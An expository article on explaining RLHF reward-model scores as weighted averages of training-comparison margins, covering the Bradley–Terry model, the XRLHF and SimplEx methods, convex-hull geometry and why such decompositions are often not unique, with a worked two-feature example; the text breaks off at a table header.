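# Explaining a reward model's scores by its training comparisons, and why such explanations are not unique

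## What is a reward model, and what is there to explain in one of its scores?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers train it on comparisons in which people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then use the scores to train a language model. The reward model usually starts out as a language model too, and developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a number.

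If a reward model gives a high score to a rude or false answer, a language model trained on its scores will tend to produce more answers like it. The reward model learned from human judgements comparing answers, so it seems reasonable to ask which of those comparisons led to a given score. Several methods produce a list of comparisons with a weight for each, but their lists can differ even when each one reproduces the score exactly.

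*RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards from rankings, divides current reward models into discriminative ones, which produce a score, and generative ones, which write out a judgement. Methods that split a score among training comparisons apply to discriminative models, because they require a numerical score.

### From comparisons to a score

A training comparison consists of a prompt x, the response people preferred, y⁺, and the response they rejected, y⁻. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants help answering a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response is a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one tells the student to blame a lack of time and let the professor deal with it.

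Real datasets hold many thousands of comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Because people disagree, training needs a model of noisy choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r(x, y) and sets the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at

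P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. The score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so a lead of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Zeng and colleagues show one way to derive the formula. Suppose a person perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of picking a response is exactly the sigmoid of its score lead. Using the formula doesn't require believing that people choose this way. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, recommends reading the model as a local approximation, since real labels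 also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement about values.

Training then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It maximises the mean log-likelihood, which is the average of log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)) over the N comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression with score differences as its input.

### Feature vectors, difference vectors and margins

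Most of the network's computation goes into producing a list of numbers at the last hidden layer, the feature vector φ(x, y). The final layer, the linear head θ, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the score θ·φ(x, y). *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a software library of the same name to analyze the open model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, whose feature vector has 4,096 entries. In practice, the head often adds a constant b as well, but comparisons cannot train it, for a reason explained below.

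For each comparison, subtract the rejected response's feature vector from the preferred one's. The result is the difference vector:

dᵢ = φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻).

The margin, θ·dᵢ, is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Say the preferred response has features (5, 2), the rejected one has (2, 1), and the head is (0.5, 0.5). The scores are 3.5 and 1.5, the difference vector is (3, 1), and the margin is 2. A pair with features (−1, 0) and (−4, −1) has the same difference vector, and as far as the head's training goes the two pairs are interchangeable. The mean log-likelihood contains nothing but difference vectors:

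L(θ) = (1/N) Σ log σ(θ·dᵢ) = (1/N) Σ [θ·dᵢ − log(1 + exp(θ·dᵢ))].

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the second form to show that each term rises with its margin. Each comparison therefore pushes its own margin up, but less strongly as the margin grows.

How much force depends on two things. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out the gradient of a single comparison, meaning the direction and strength with which it moves the parameters. For the head it is

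(1 − σ(θ·dᵢ)) dᵢ.

The first factor is the prediction error, which is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. The second is the difference vector, so a pair whose responses lie far apart in feature space moves the head more than a closer pair with the same prediction error. The comparisons behind a score therefore do not all influence it equally. Xie and colleagues regard the effect of distance as a defect. On the reward-model benchmark RewardBench, they found that the reasoning pairs lay closest together and had the smallest gradients, although a single logical error can make one response worthless.

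This account makes the simplifying assumption that training adjusts only θ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take φ as known and fixed in their theory, but note that reward training in InstructGPT can also update φ. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing which comparisons to collect, likewise treats the last layer as a Bradley–Terry regression on fixed features. The algebra is exact for the head, given the finished model's features, but it leaves out how the same comparisons shaped those features.

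### Only score differences count

If every response to one prompt gains 100 points, the margin of any comparison on that prompt becomes (r(x, y⁺) + 100) − (r(x, y⁻) + 100), which equals the original margin. The probabilities and the likelihood therefore do not change. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that these shifts leave the probabilities unchanged for rankings of any length as well as for pairs. The head's constant b cancels in the same way, so its gradient is zero.

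In general, then, more than one reward function maximises the likelihood. Zeng and colleagues note that choosing one takes outside information, such as a known score for some reference response. In practice, developers fix the zero point by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, for InstructGPT, OpenAI added a constant to the scores so that the labellers' demonstration answers averaged zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two current methods: subtracting the mean score afterwards, or adding a loss term that penalises a nonzero mean.

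The same guide calls both the scale and the offset of raw scores arbitrary. That is fair when comparing reward models with each other, but the loss does depend on scale, since doubling every score turns a probability of 0.88 into 0.98. The comparisons don't constrain the offset at all. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, therefore hold that a score has no clear meaning outside a comparison. This is a problem for any attempt to explain one score on its own, because adding a constant to every score can change the explanation without changing any preference.

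### What the score is for

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left to itself this process can end in strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. It maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a fixed prompt, Zhao derives the ideal solution:

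π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

In the ideal language model, each response's probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1, the factor for a response that scores 2 is about 7.4 times the factor for one that scores 0; at β = 0.5, it is about 55 times. Actual training only approximates this solution, because no one can list all possible responses. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt multiplies all the factors equally, and the rescaling cancels this, so the zero point doesn't affect the ideal language model either.

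Liu and colleagues start with a language model that still gives a bad response after RLHF. They reason that the reward model must have scored the response highly, so explaining the response means explaining the score. The score was not necessarily high, because by the formula above, a response with a middling score can be common if the starting model already produced it often. Still, in standard RLHF the comparisons affect the language model only through the score, so the score is the right quantity to trace back to them.

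Liu and colleagues have practical reasons to ask which training comparisons account for a score like this one. Some comparisons are labeled the wrong way round, because an annotator made a mistake or someone tampered with the data. Others make the model more accurate on one kind of prompt but less accurate on another. A developer who could find the comparisons behind a bad score could try to undo their effect.

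Other methods explain reward models without going back to the training data. Jiang and colleagues rewrite responses along attributes such as harmlessness and check whether the model's ranking flips. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to describe the rewarded behaviours in words. Nadaf splits scores among the network's internal components and measures how concepts align with the reward head. These methods identify what in a response or in the network raises the score, whereas the question here is which human judgements are responsible for it.

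### A small example

With two features instead of 4,096, the arithmetic fits on a page. Take four training comparisons and the head θ = (0.5, 0.5).

| Comparison | Difference vector | Margin θ·dᵢ | Probability of the recorded choice | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d₁ = (1.2, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.769 | 0.231 |
| 2 | d₂ = (3, 1) | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 3 | d₃ = (1, 3) | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
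| 4 | d₄ = (4, 4) | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

All four margins are positive, so the head ranks each pair the way people did. That causes a technical problem. Doubling θ doubles every margin and raises the likelihood, tripling it raises the likelihood further, and so on without end. The likelihood alone has no best θ. The usual remedy is a penalty on large heads, so that training maximises

L(θ) − (λ/2)|θ|²,

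where |θ|² is the sum of the squared entries of θ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has exactly one optimum, and for λ ≈ 0.4133 it is (0.5, 0.5). To check, multiply each difference vector by its prediction error and average the four results, which gives (0.2066, 0.2066). The penalty pulls the other way by λθ, which is the same vector, so nothing is left to move the head. There is nothing special about this λ except that it makes the head come out in round numbers.

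The target is the feature vector of a new response, (2, 2). Its score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Comparisons 2 and 3 also have margins of 2, which means an 88% chance that people prefer one response in the pair to the other. The target's score doesn't give such a probability, because the target isn't paired with another response. The score is a margin only over an imaginary response whose features are all zero.

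The question of what accounts for the score of 2 can be understood in three ways. We can ask which comparisons the target resembles, and answer by combining the four difference vectors to produce (2, 2). We can also ask how training arrived at the head (0.5, 0.5), which produces every score the model gives, and how much each comparison contributes to the 2 through that head. Or we can ask what the target would have scored if the model had been trained without one of the four comparisons.

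## How can a score be written as a weighted average of training comparisons?

The target of the small example, (2, 2), is halfway between the difference vectors of comparisons 2 and 3, because half of (3, 1) plus half of (1, 3) is (2, 2). Both comparisons have a margin of 2, and half of each margin adds up to 1 + 1 = 2, the target's score. Whenever a weighted sum of difference vectors equals the target, the same weighted sum of their margins equals the target's score.

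### The identity

Write φ* for the target and suppose that φ* = Σ wᵢdᵢ for some weights wᵢ. The linear head only multiplies and adds, so

score = θ·φ* = θ·(Σ wᵢdᵢ) = Σ wᵢ(θ·dᵢ) = Σ wᵢ × marginᵢ.

This proof holds for any weights, even negative ones. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, the target has a convex decomposition and its score is a weighted average of margins. The score must then lie between the smallest and largest margins used. The largest margin in the example is 4, so a response that scores 5 has no convex decomposition.

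The proof holds for any θ, however training produced it. If the head is (1, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5), the margins of comparisons 2 and 3 become 3 and 1. The target still scores 2, which equals ½ × 3 + ½ × 1. The same weights work for every head because they depend only on the feature vectors. They express the target's vector as a combination of the difference vectors, so applying any head gives the target's score as the same combination of the margins.

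### Explanations from reference examples

The idea is older than its use on reward models. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimplEx, a method that explains a prediction about one case as a mixture of other cases chosen by the user, called the corpus. For instance, a doctor may want to understand a risk model's prediction for a new patient in terms of patients the doctor already knows. The corpus need not come from the training data, which users often can't get.

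SimplEx mixes the vectors that the network computes at its last hidden layer. If the final layer is linear, the weights that reproduce the new patient's vector also reproduce the prediction. For a classifier, Crabbé and colleagues apply this to the raw outputs, before the step that converts them into probabilities. Mixing the patients' records directly would not work because a neural network is not linear in its input, so a record halfway between two patients does not generally get the average of their two predictions.

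SimplEx finds the weights by starting with equal ones and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the squared distance between the mixture and the target. A softmax function keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one. A user who wants a short explanation can add a penalty that pushes all but K of the weights towards zero. When the target lies outside the convex hull of the corpus, no mixture reproduces it exactly. The best mixture is then the nearest point of the hull, and its distance from the target is the residual. Crabbé and colleagues treat a large residual as a warning that the patient is unlike any mixture of the corpus patients, so the doctor should be more sceptical of the prediction.

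*Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of explanation to make decisions. Its Accountable Offline Controller learns from a fixed log of past decisions and outcomes, such as treatments and how patients fared. A network converts the current situation, its history and a possible action into a vector, and a linear function of that vector predicts the outcome. The controller samples possible actions and, for each one, searches for a small group of past cases whose hull contains the vector. It estimates the action's value as the weighted average of those cases' outcomes. It takes the action with the highest estimate, excluding any whose residual exceeds a set threshold.

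The average is exact only when it uses the outcomes the network predicts for those past cases. The controller averages the recorded outcomes instead, so its estimate also includes the network's error in fitting them.

Sun and colleagues limit each group to d + 1 cases, where d is the length of the vector. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that this limit does not reduce coverage. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) states that any point in the convex hull of a finite set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set. An explanation therefore needs at most three comparisons when there are two features, but may need up to 4,097 when there are 4,096, which is far more than anyone would read.

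### From single examples to comparisons

SimplEx and the controller both explain one case by other cases of the same kind. With a reward model, the case to explain is a single response, but each training item is a pair of responses. Liu and colleagues give this mismatch as the reason they could not apply the earlier methods unchanged. Their method, XRLHF ("explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback"), which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025, represents each pair by its difference vector. That vector has as many entries as the target, so the same geometry applies.

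Because of the subtraction, a comparison can rank as close to the target even when the target is more like the rejected response than the preferred one. For example, the pair from the previous section whose preferred response has features (5, 2) and whose rejected response has features (2, 1) has the difference vector (3, 1), the same as comparison 2. The target (2, 2) is 1.41 from that difference vector, 3 from the preferred response and 1 from the rejected response.

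Many heads add a constant b to the score, and the subtraction cancels it in every margin. A weighted average of margins therefore gives θ·φ* without b, and explaining the full score requires adding b as a separate term that no comparison accounts for. Crabbé and colleagues don't need a separate term, because every corpus example's output contains b and the weights sum to one, so the average also contains b.

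### Are the margins of training comparisons high?

Liu and colleagues base XRLHF on the argument that the difference vectors of the training comparisons have high margins, because training maximises a likelihood that rises with every margin. A target close to some of these vectors, or between them, should then have a high score too.

But all the comparisons share one head, so raising one margin can lower another. Suppose three people compare the same two responses, and two prefer A while the third prefers B. The third comparison has the opposite difference vector, so if A scores m higher than B, the margins are m, m and −m. The likelihood is highest when the model gives A a probability of 2/3, which means m is about 0.69. The third comparison therefore has a margin of about −0.69 even when training has maximized the likelihood.

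Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, measured how common this is. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, using a different data order for each model. They averaged each training comparison's margin over the ten models, and about 25% of the averages were negative. One comparison about how to study for a test averaged −5.86. Another, in which the preferred response refuses to give out a singer's home address, averaged 9.16. Many other averages were close to zero.

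This is the most direct evidence against the premise. It comes from HH-RLHF, and one of the two datasets on which Liu and colleagues tested their method is a reformatted version of HH-RLHF. The share could differ for their models, but it would have to be much smaller before it was safe to assume that training comparisons have high margins.

Some of the negative margins probably come from wrong labels. Wang and colleagues also computed margins for held-out comparisons and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 96% of the 500 comparisons with the highest average margins, but only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. They acknowledge that GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but its mistakes alone are unlikely to explain that gap. The amount of noise also varies widely between datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues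 (2026) ran an automatic error-finding tool that flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF but under 4% in another human-labelled dataset, HelpSteer. Their samples are single rated responses, not comparisons, so the 39% isn't a share of negative margins.

Wrong labels lower margins generally. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the preferred and rejected responses in part of HH-RLHF. The mean margin of a DeBERTa-based model halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and that of the larger Gemma-2-2B halved at about 33%. With half the labels flipped, a Bradley–Terry model does no better than chance, which *PaTaRM* (2025) attributes to the single score having to fit contradictory labels.

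Correctly labelled comparisons can have low margins too. A margin can't exceed the length of the head times the length of the difference vector, so two responses with nearly the same features can't have a large margin. Such pairs also get the weak updates that Xie and colleagues described. *Less is More* (2025) found margins clustered around zero on three common datasets, including HH-RLHF and the summarisation dataset TL;DR, which Liu and colleagues also used. This is weaker evidence here, because the margins came from a model fine-tuned on 2,000 of the comparisons and from a separate reward model.

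The identity still holds, because it uses each comparison's actual margin, but not every listed comparison helps cause a high score. A comparison with weight 0.3 and margin −1 contributes −0.3, which lowers the weighted average. This matters for finding mislabeled comparisons, which is one of Liu and colleagues' aims. They show a comparison about becoming an Amazon seller in which, by their reading, the rejected response is better because it names specific places to look for help. If the other comparisons led the trained model to score that response higher despite the label, the comparison's margin is negative and it can't raise a score in this calculation. A list of comparisons should therefore give each one's margin next to its weight.

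### Nearest neighbours or an exact decomposition

Liu and colleagues start from two ways of choosing comparisons. One is to take the nearest neighbours, the comparisons whose difference vectors lie closest to the target. This is quick, but if even the nearest neighbour is not close to the target, its margin may be quite different from the score. In the small example, the nearest neighbour is comparison 1, at a distance of 1.13, and its margin is 1.2, while the score is 2. Comparisons 2 and 3 are farther away, at 1.41, but their margins equal the score.

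The other way is a convex decomposition, which reproduces the score exactly however far away the comparisons are, but several decompositions may fit the same target. XRLHF combines the two ideas by requiring a decomposition and preferring one that uses nearby comparisons. It first has to make sure that a decomposition exists.

### Targets outside the hull

XRLHF first replaces the target with the nearest point of the convex hull of all N difference vectors. This is called projection. If the target is inside the hull already, projection leaves it where it is. Finding the nearest point means choosing N weights, none negative and summing to one, that minimise the squared distance

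|φ* − Σ wᵢdᵢ|².

This problem is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a quadratic quantity under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it. The solution is a set of weights, so this step already gives XRLHF a convex decomposition of the projected point. The later steps search for another decomposition because this one may put weight on comparisons far from the target.

If the target was outside the hull, the weighted average of margins gives the score of the projected point instead of the target's own. Crabbé and colleagues prove a bound on the difference, and Sun and colleagues use the same one. For a reward model it reads

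|score − Σ wᵢ × marginᵢ| ≤ |θ| × residual.

The left side is the size of θ·(φ* − φ̂), where φ̂ is the projected point, and the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. In the example, the head has length 0.71. A response with features (5, 5) scores 5, and the nearest point of the hull is d₄ = (4, 4), with a margin of 4. The residual is 1.41, so the bound on the error is 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 1, and the actual error is exactly 1. A response with features (4, 0) also has a residual of 1.41, so the bound is the same. But its nearest point is d₂ = (3, 1), and its score and the margin of comparison 2 are both 2, so the error is zero.

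Anyone who has the model can compute the score and the weighted average and compare them directly, without a bound. In the second case, (4, 0), the two numbers are equal even though the response's features are well outside anything the comparisons can produce, because the difference lies in a direction that doesn't affect this head's score. Checking that the numbers agree is therefore not enough.

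Most targets probably lie outside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new data point almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a ball, the dataset must exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d points before a new one is likely to fall inside. At d = 4,096, that number has more than 600 digits. In their experiments, most test images also fell outside the hull when represented by learned features. With only 30 of the 512 features of a trained image network, between 0% and 14% of test images were inside, depending on the dataset. Using more features could not raise that share, because a point inside the hull in all 512 dimensions is also inside in any 30 of them.

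Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes this conclusion. He compressed the networks' internal vectors with an autoencoder, a network trained to reduce data to fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. In the smaller space, most test points lay inside the hull. That may well be a better description of how networks generalise, but it doesn't help to decompose a score, because the identity needs a space in which the score is a linear function, and an autoencoder's compressed space generally isn't one. It would help if the feature vectors lay close to a flat, low-dimensional subspace, since Balestriero and colleagues found that the chance of a new point falling inside the hull depends on the dimension of that subspace.

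Whatever the two responses in a training pair share tends to cancel in their difference vector, but it stays in the target, which has nothing subtracted from it. This gives some reason to expect larger residuals for reward models than when the target and the reference examples are all single cases. Without the residual, a reader cannot tell how much of the response a decomposition covers.

### Finding a nearby set

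With the projected point φ̂ in hand, XRLHF looks for a set S of training comparisons that minimises the total distance

Σ |dᵢ − φ̂|, summed over the comparisons in S,

on the condition that φ̂ lies in the convex hull of S. Such a set always exists, because the full dataset meets the condition. The hard part is searching. Four comparisons form 15 non-empty sets, and each further comparison roughly doubles the number. Liu and colleagues class the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, so they use a greedy algorithm that makes the best-looking choice at each step:

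1. Rank all training comparisons by the distance from their difference vector to φ̂.
2. Add the nearest comparison that is not yet in S.
3. Check whether the hull of S contains φ̂. If it does, stop and return S with the weights; if not, go back to step 2.

The check in step 3 is a linear program with no objective. It searches for any non-negative weights that sum to one and produce φ̂ from the comparisons in S. If such weights exist, they are the decomposition; otherwise, the hull does not yet contain φ̂.

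In the example, (2, 2) is inside the hull, so projection changes nothing. The algorithm then runs as follows.

| Comparison added | Distance to the target | Hull of the set so far | Contains (2, 2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | the point (1.2, 1.2) | no |
| 2 | 1.41 | a line segment from (1.2, 1.2) to (3, 1) | no |
| 3 | 1.41 | a triangle | yes, on its edge |

The result is the set {d₁, d₂, d₃} with weights 0, ½ and ½ and a total distance of 3.96. The set {d₂, d₃} gives the same decomposition with a total of 2.83, the smallest possible. No single comparison equals the target, and the only pairs with a smaller total are those that combine comparison 1 with comparison 2 or 3, whose line segments both miss the target. The algorithm added comparison 1 because it was nearest and had no step for removing it. The total counts each member's distance in full, whatever its weight, so comparison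 1 adds 1.13 even though it contributes nothing to the score.

Deleting comparisons with zero weight would fix this case but not every case. For example, three difference vectors could lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 1 unit from a target at the centre, with a fourth vector 1.5 units from the target, directly opposite one of the corners. The algorithm adds the three corners, each with a weight of ⅓, and stops before reaching the fourth vector. The total distance is 3. But the target also lies between the fourth vector and the corner opposite it, so a weighted average of those two would equal the target with a total distance of only 2.5.

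The one theorem that Liu and colleagues prove about the algorithm concerns its running time. For N comparisons and d features it is at most of the order of

N log N + Nd + N²d + N^3.5 + N^4.5.

The last term comes from the loop, which may have to solve N linear programs, each taking on the order of N^3.5 time. This polynomial time is far better than trying every set, but doubling the dataset still multiplies the last term by about 23. In practice the loop stops early. In one experiment with 44,800 training comparisons, the sets for all the unsatisfactory responses together held 1,073 comparisons, so no single run can have added more than that. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the returned set is the closest one, or even near it.

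### A worked case: what to wear to an interview

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who has a job interview at a coffee shop. The user says the shop is relaxed and most of its customers are students, but still wants to look professional. The language model recommends soft leggings or high-rise jeans with a loose T-shirt, and perhaps a cropped jacket or flared trousers. Liu and colleagues consider this a bad response because the clothes are too casual.

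From the comparisons that XRLHF identified, Liu and colleagues pick out two as representative. In the first, a user asks for comfortable, casual trousers for girls, and the preferred response suggests leggings, high-waisted trousers or a flared leg, possibly with a cropped jacket. The second is about dressing for an interview without being able to afford a stylist. Its preferred response says that nice clothes the user already owns will do, but that a stylist might be the better choice if the user has only worn-out clothes. Liu and colleagues think the first comparison steered the model towards casual clothes and the second failed to teach it to recommend formal ones.

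The response closely overlaps with the first comparison, even in the leggings and the cropped jacket. That comparison was labelled correctly, since casual clothes were the right answer to its question. The advice was wrong only when applied to an interview.

The method uses the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, but this reading considers only the preferred one. In the first comparison, the rejected response recommends jeans, khakis or workout pants, which are just as casual as the leggings and cropped jacket in the preferred response. If the model's features record how casual an outfit is, that part largely cancels in the difference vector. The other differences remain, including the specific clothes, tone and length, since the preferred response is longer and chattier. The comparison may still have helped raise the score, but perhaps more for its style than for its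 casual clothes. Liu and colleagues show the two comparisons without their weights or margins, so we can't tell from the example how much of the score either one accounts for.

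## When do several decompositions fit the same score equally well?

In the small example, the target (2, 2) is halfway between the difference vectors of comparisons 2 and 3. It also lies on the line between the other two, because

5/7 × (1.2, 1.2) + 2/7 × (4, 4) = (2, 2).

Comparisons 1 and 4 have margins of 1.2 and 4, so their weighted average is 0.857 + 1.143 = 2, which is again the target's score. The score can therefore be credited entirely to comparisons 2 and 3 or entirely to comparisons 1 and 4, and both explanations are exact. When plotted, the four difference vectors are the corners of a kite, and the target is the point where its diagonals cross.

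Any mixture of the two explanations is also exact. If the second explanation has share t and the first has share 1 − t, the four weights are 5t/7, (1 − t)/2, (1 − t)/2 and 2t/7. For every t from 0 to 1, these weights are nonnegative, sum to one, and reproduce (2, 2). The table gives each comparison's contribution to the score, which is its weight times its margin.

| Share t | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 | Comparison 4 | Total |
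|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ½ | 0.429 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0 | 0 | 1.143 | 2 |

Comparison 4 can account for anywhere from 0% to 57% of the score. No comparison is indispensable, since each has a weight of zero in at least one exact explanation. Knowing the head doesn't help us choose between the two explanations, because both give the right score under every possible head.

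The crossing diagonals make this target a convenient example, but other targets inside the kite also have more than one decomposition. The point (2.1, 2) is a weighted average of comparisons 2, 3 and 4 with weights of about 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03. It is also a weighted average of comparisons 1, 2 and 4 with weights of about 0.66, 0.05 and 0.29, so the weight on comparison 2 depends heavily on which explanation is used.

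Liu and colleagues write that finding a decomposition can be "an ill-posed problem because there could be multiple ...". A problem is ill-posed if, for example, it has more than one solution. XRLHF deals with this by preferring nearby comparisons, but the range of feasible combinations depends on where the target lies.

### When there is only one decomposition

Crabbé and colleagues give a condition under which the weights are unique, and start from an example where they are not. In their example, the corpus has three vectors, and the third is halfway between the other two, so h₃ = ½h₁ + ½h₂. Substituting for h₃ shows that ¾h₁ + ¼h₂ and ½h₁ + ½h₃ are the same point. This point has more than one decomposition because h₃ is itself a mixture of h₁ and h₂.

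Affine independence is the exact way to rule out such redundancy. Vectors d₁, …, d_N are affinely independent if the only numbers λᵢ that satisfy both

Σ λᵢdᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢ = 0

are all zero. Equivalently, no vector in the set equals a sum of the others with weights that add up to one, where negative weights count as well. Two different points are always affinely independent. Three points are if they don't lie on one line, and four are if they don't lie in one plane.

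Crabbé and colleagues state that if the corpus vectors dᵢ are affinely independent, every point in their convex hull has exactly one convex decomposition. To prove this, suppose a point has two decompositions, with weights wᵢ and vᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)dᵢ = 0. Each set of weights sums to 1, so the differences wᵢ − vᵢ sum to 0. Affine independence then implies that every difference is zero, so the two decompositions are the same.

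The small example fails the condition because the numbers 10, −7, −7 and 4 add up to zero and 10d₁ − 7d₂ − 7d₃ + 4d₄ is also zero. These four numbers are 14 times the differences between the weights of the two explanations.

At most d + 1 vectors in d dimensions can be affinely independent. Subtracting the first of d + 2 vectors from each of the others leaves d + 1 vectors in d dimensions, so some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, equals zero. When this combination is written in terms of the original vectors, the first vector's coefficient is the negative of the sum of the others. All the coefficients therefore add up to zero, so the original vectors are not affinely independent. In two dimensions the limit is three vectors, and the example has four.

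Crabbé and colleagues suggest building an affinely independent corpus by adding examples one at a time and skipping any that is an affine combination of those already included. This suits a doctor choosing reference patients, but it is harder to justify for a reward model's training data, because the model was trained on every comparison. With 2,048 features, the corpus could keep at most 2,049 comparisons, and which ones it kept would depend on the order in which they were considered.

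### Short explanations and how to reach them

Carathéodory's theorem, by which a target in the hull never needs more than d + 1 comparisons, has a proof that doubles as a recipe for shortening an explanation:

1. Take a decomposition with more than d + 1 positive weights. The vectors involved cannot be affinely independent, so there are numbers λᵢ, not all zero, that add up to zero and for which Σ λᵢdᵢ = 0.
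2. Subtract a small multiple of λᵢ from each weight. The weights still sum to one and still reproduce the target.
3. Increase the multiple until some weight reaches zero, and drop that comparison.
4. Repeat until at most d + 1 comparisons are left.

The even mixture in the example has weights 0.357, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.143, and the λᵢ can be 10, −7, −7 and 4. Subtracting a multiple of the λᵢ lowers the weights of comparisons 1 and 4 until both reach zero, which leaves comparisons 2 and 3 with weight 0.5 each. The recipe also works with all the signs reversed, but then comparisons 2 and 3 disappear and comparisons 1 and 4 remain. So the theorem guarantees a short explanation, but which one the reader sees can depend on the choice of sign.

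For nearly all targets inside the hull, d + 1 is also the minimum number of comparisons. The hull of d or fewer vectors has no volume, just as a line segment in a plane has no area. A finite dataset has only finitely many such hulls, and together they still have no volume, so nearly all targets inside the full hull lie outside them. The target (2, 2) needs only two comparisons because it lies on the line segment between their vectors, while the nearby target (2.1, 2) needs three.

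### How large the set of decompositions is

The N weights in a decomposition must satisfy d + 1 equations, one for each of the d features and one that makes the weights sum to one. Unless all the difference vectors lie in an affine subspace of dimension less than d, these equations are independent, and the weights can change in N − d − 1 independent directions while still satisfying them.

The ban on negative weights could still block these changes. It doesn't if the target lies strictly inside the hull, because then there is a decomposition in which every weight is positive. To construct one, start from the average of all the difference vectors, where each comparison has the weight 1/N. Draw a line from there to the target and slightly past it, to a point p that is still in the hull. The target is a weighted average of p and the overall average, and the overall average gives every comparison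 some positive weight. Each weight can then fall a little before it reaches zero. The set of exact decompositions therefore has dimension

N − d − 1.

In the example this is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, which matches the single number t that described all the mixtures. One of Liu and colleagues' experiments had 44,800 comparisons and 2,048 features, which would give 42,751.

The dimension of the set of decompositions is the number of independent directions in which the weights can move, but it doesn't measure how far they can move. If a target lies just inside the edge of the hull, its decompositions may all have nearly the same weights, even though the set has the full dimension.

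### Targets outside the hull

If the target is outside the hull, XRLHF and SimplEx decompose the nearest point of the hull instead. That point is always on the hull's surface, because any point strictly inside could be moved a little closer to the target without leaving the hull.

One flat passes through the nearest point at right angles to the line from that point to the target. No difference vector lies on the target's side of this flat, because moving from the nearest point towards such a vector would reach a point of the hull closer to the target. The nearest point lies on the flat and is a weighted average of difference vectors, so if any vector behind the flat had positive weight, the average would lie behind it too. All the weight is therefore on comparisons whose difference vectors lie on the flat. These vectors span a face of the hull, such as an edge of the kite.

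A face usually has few corners. If the difference vectors are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie in the same flat of dimension d − 1, then a face contains at most d of them, they are affinely independent, and the weights are unique. Preference data can violate this assumption. If two people label the same pair of responses the same way, the two comparisons have identical difference vectors, and any weight on one can move to the other.

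For example, a response with features (5, 2) is outside the kite. The nearest point in the kite is (3.5, 2.5), the midpoint of the edge between comparisons 2 and 4, and only a weight of ½ on each comparison produces it. The weighted average of the margins is 3, but the response scores 3.5, so the explanation is unique but leaves out half a point of the score.

| Target | Position | Convex decompositions | Residual | Score | Average of margins |
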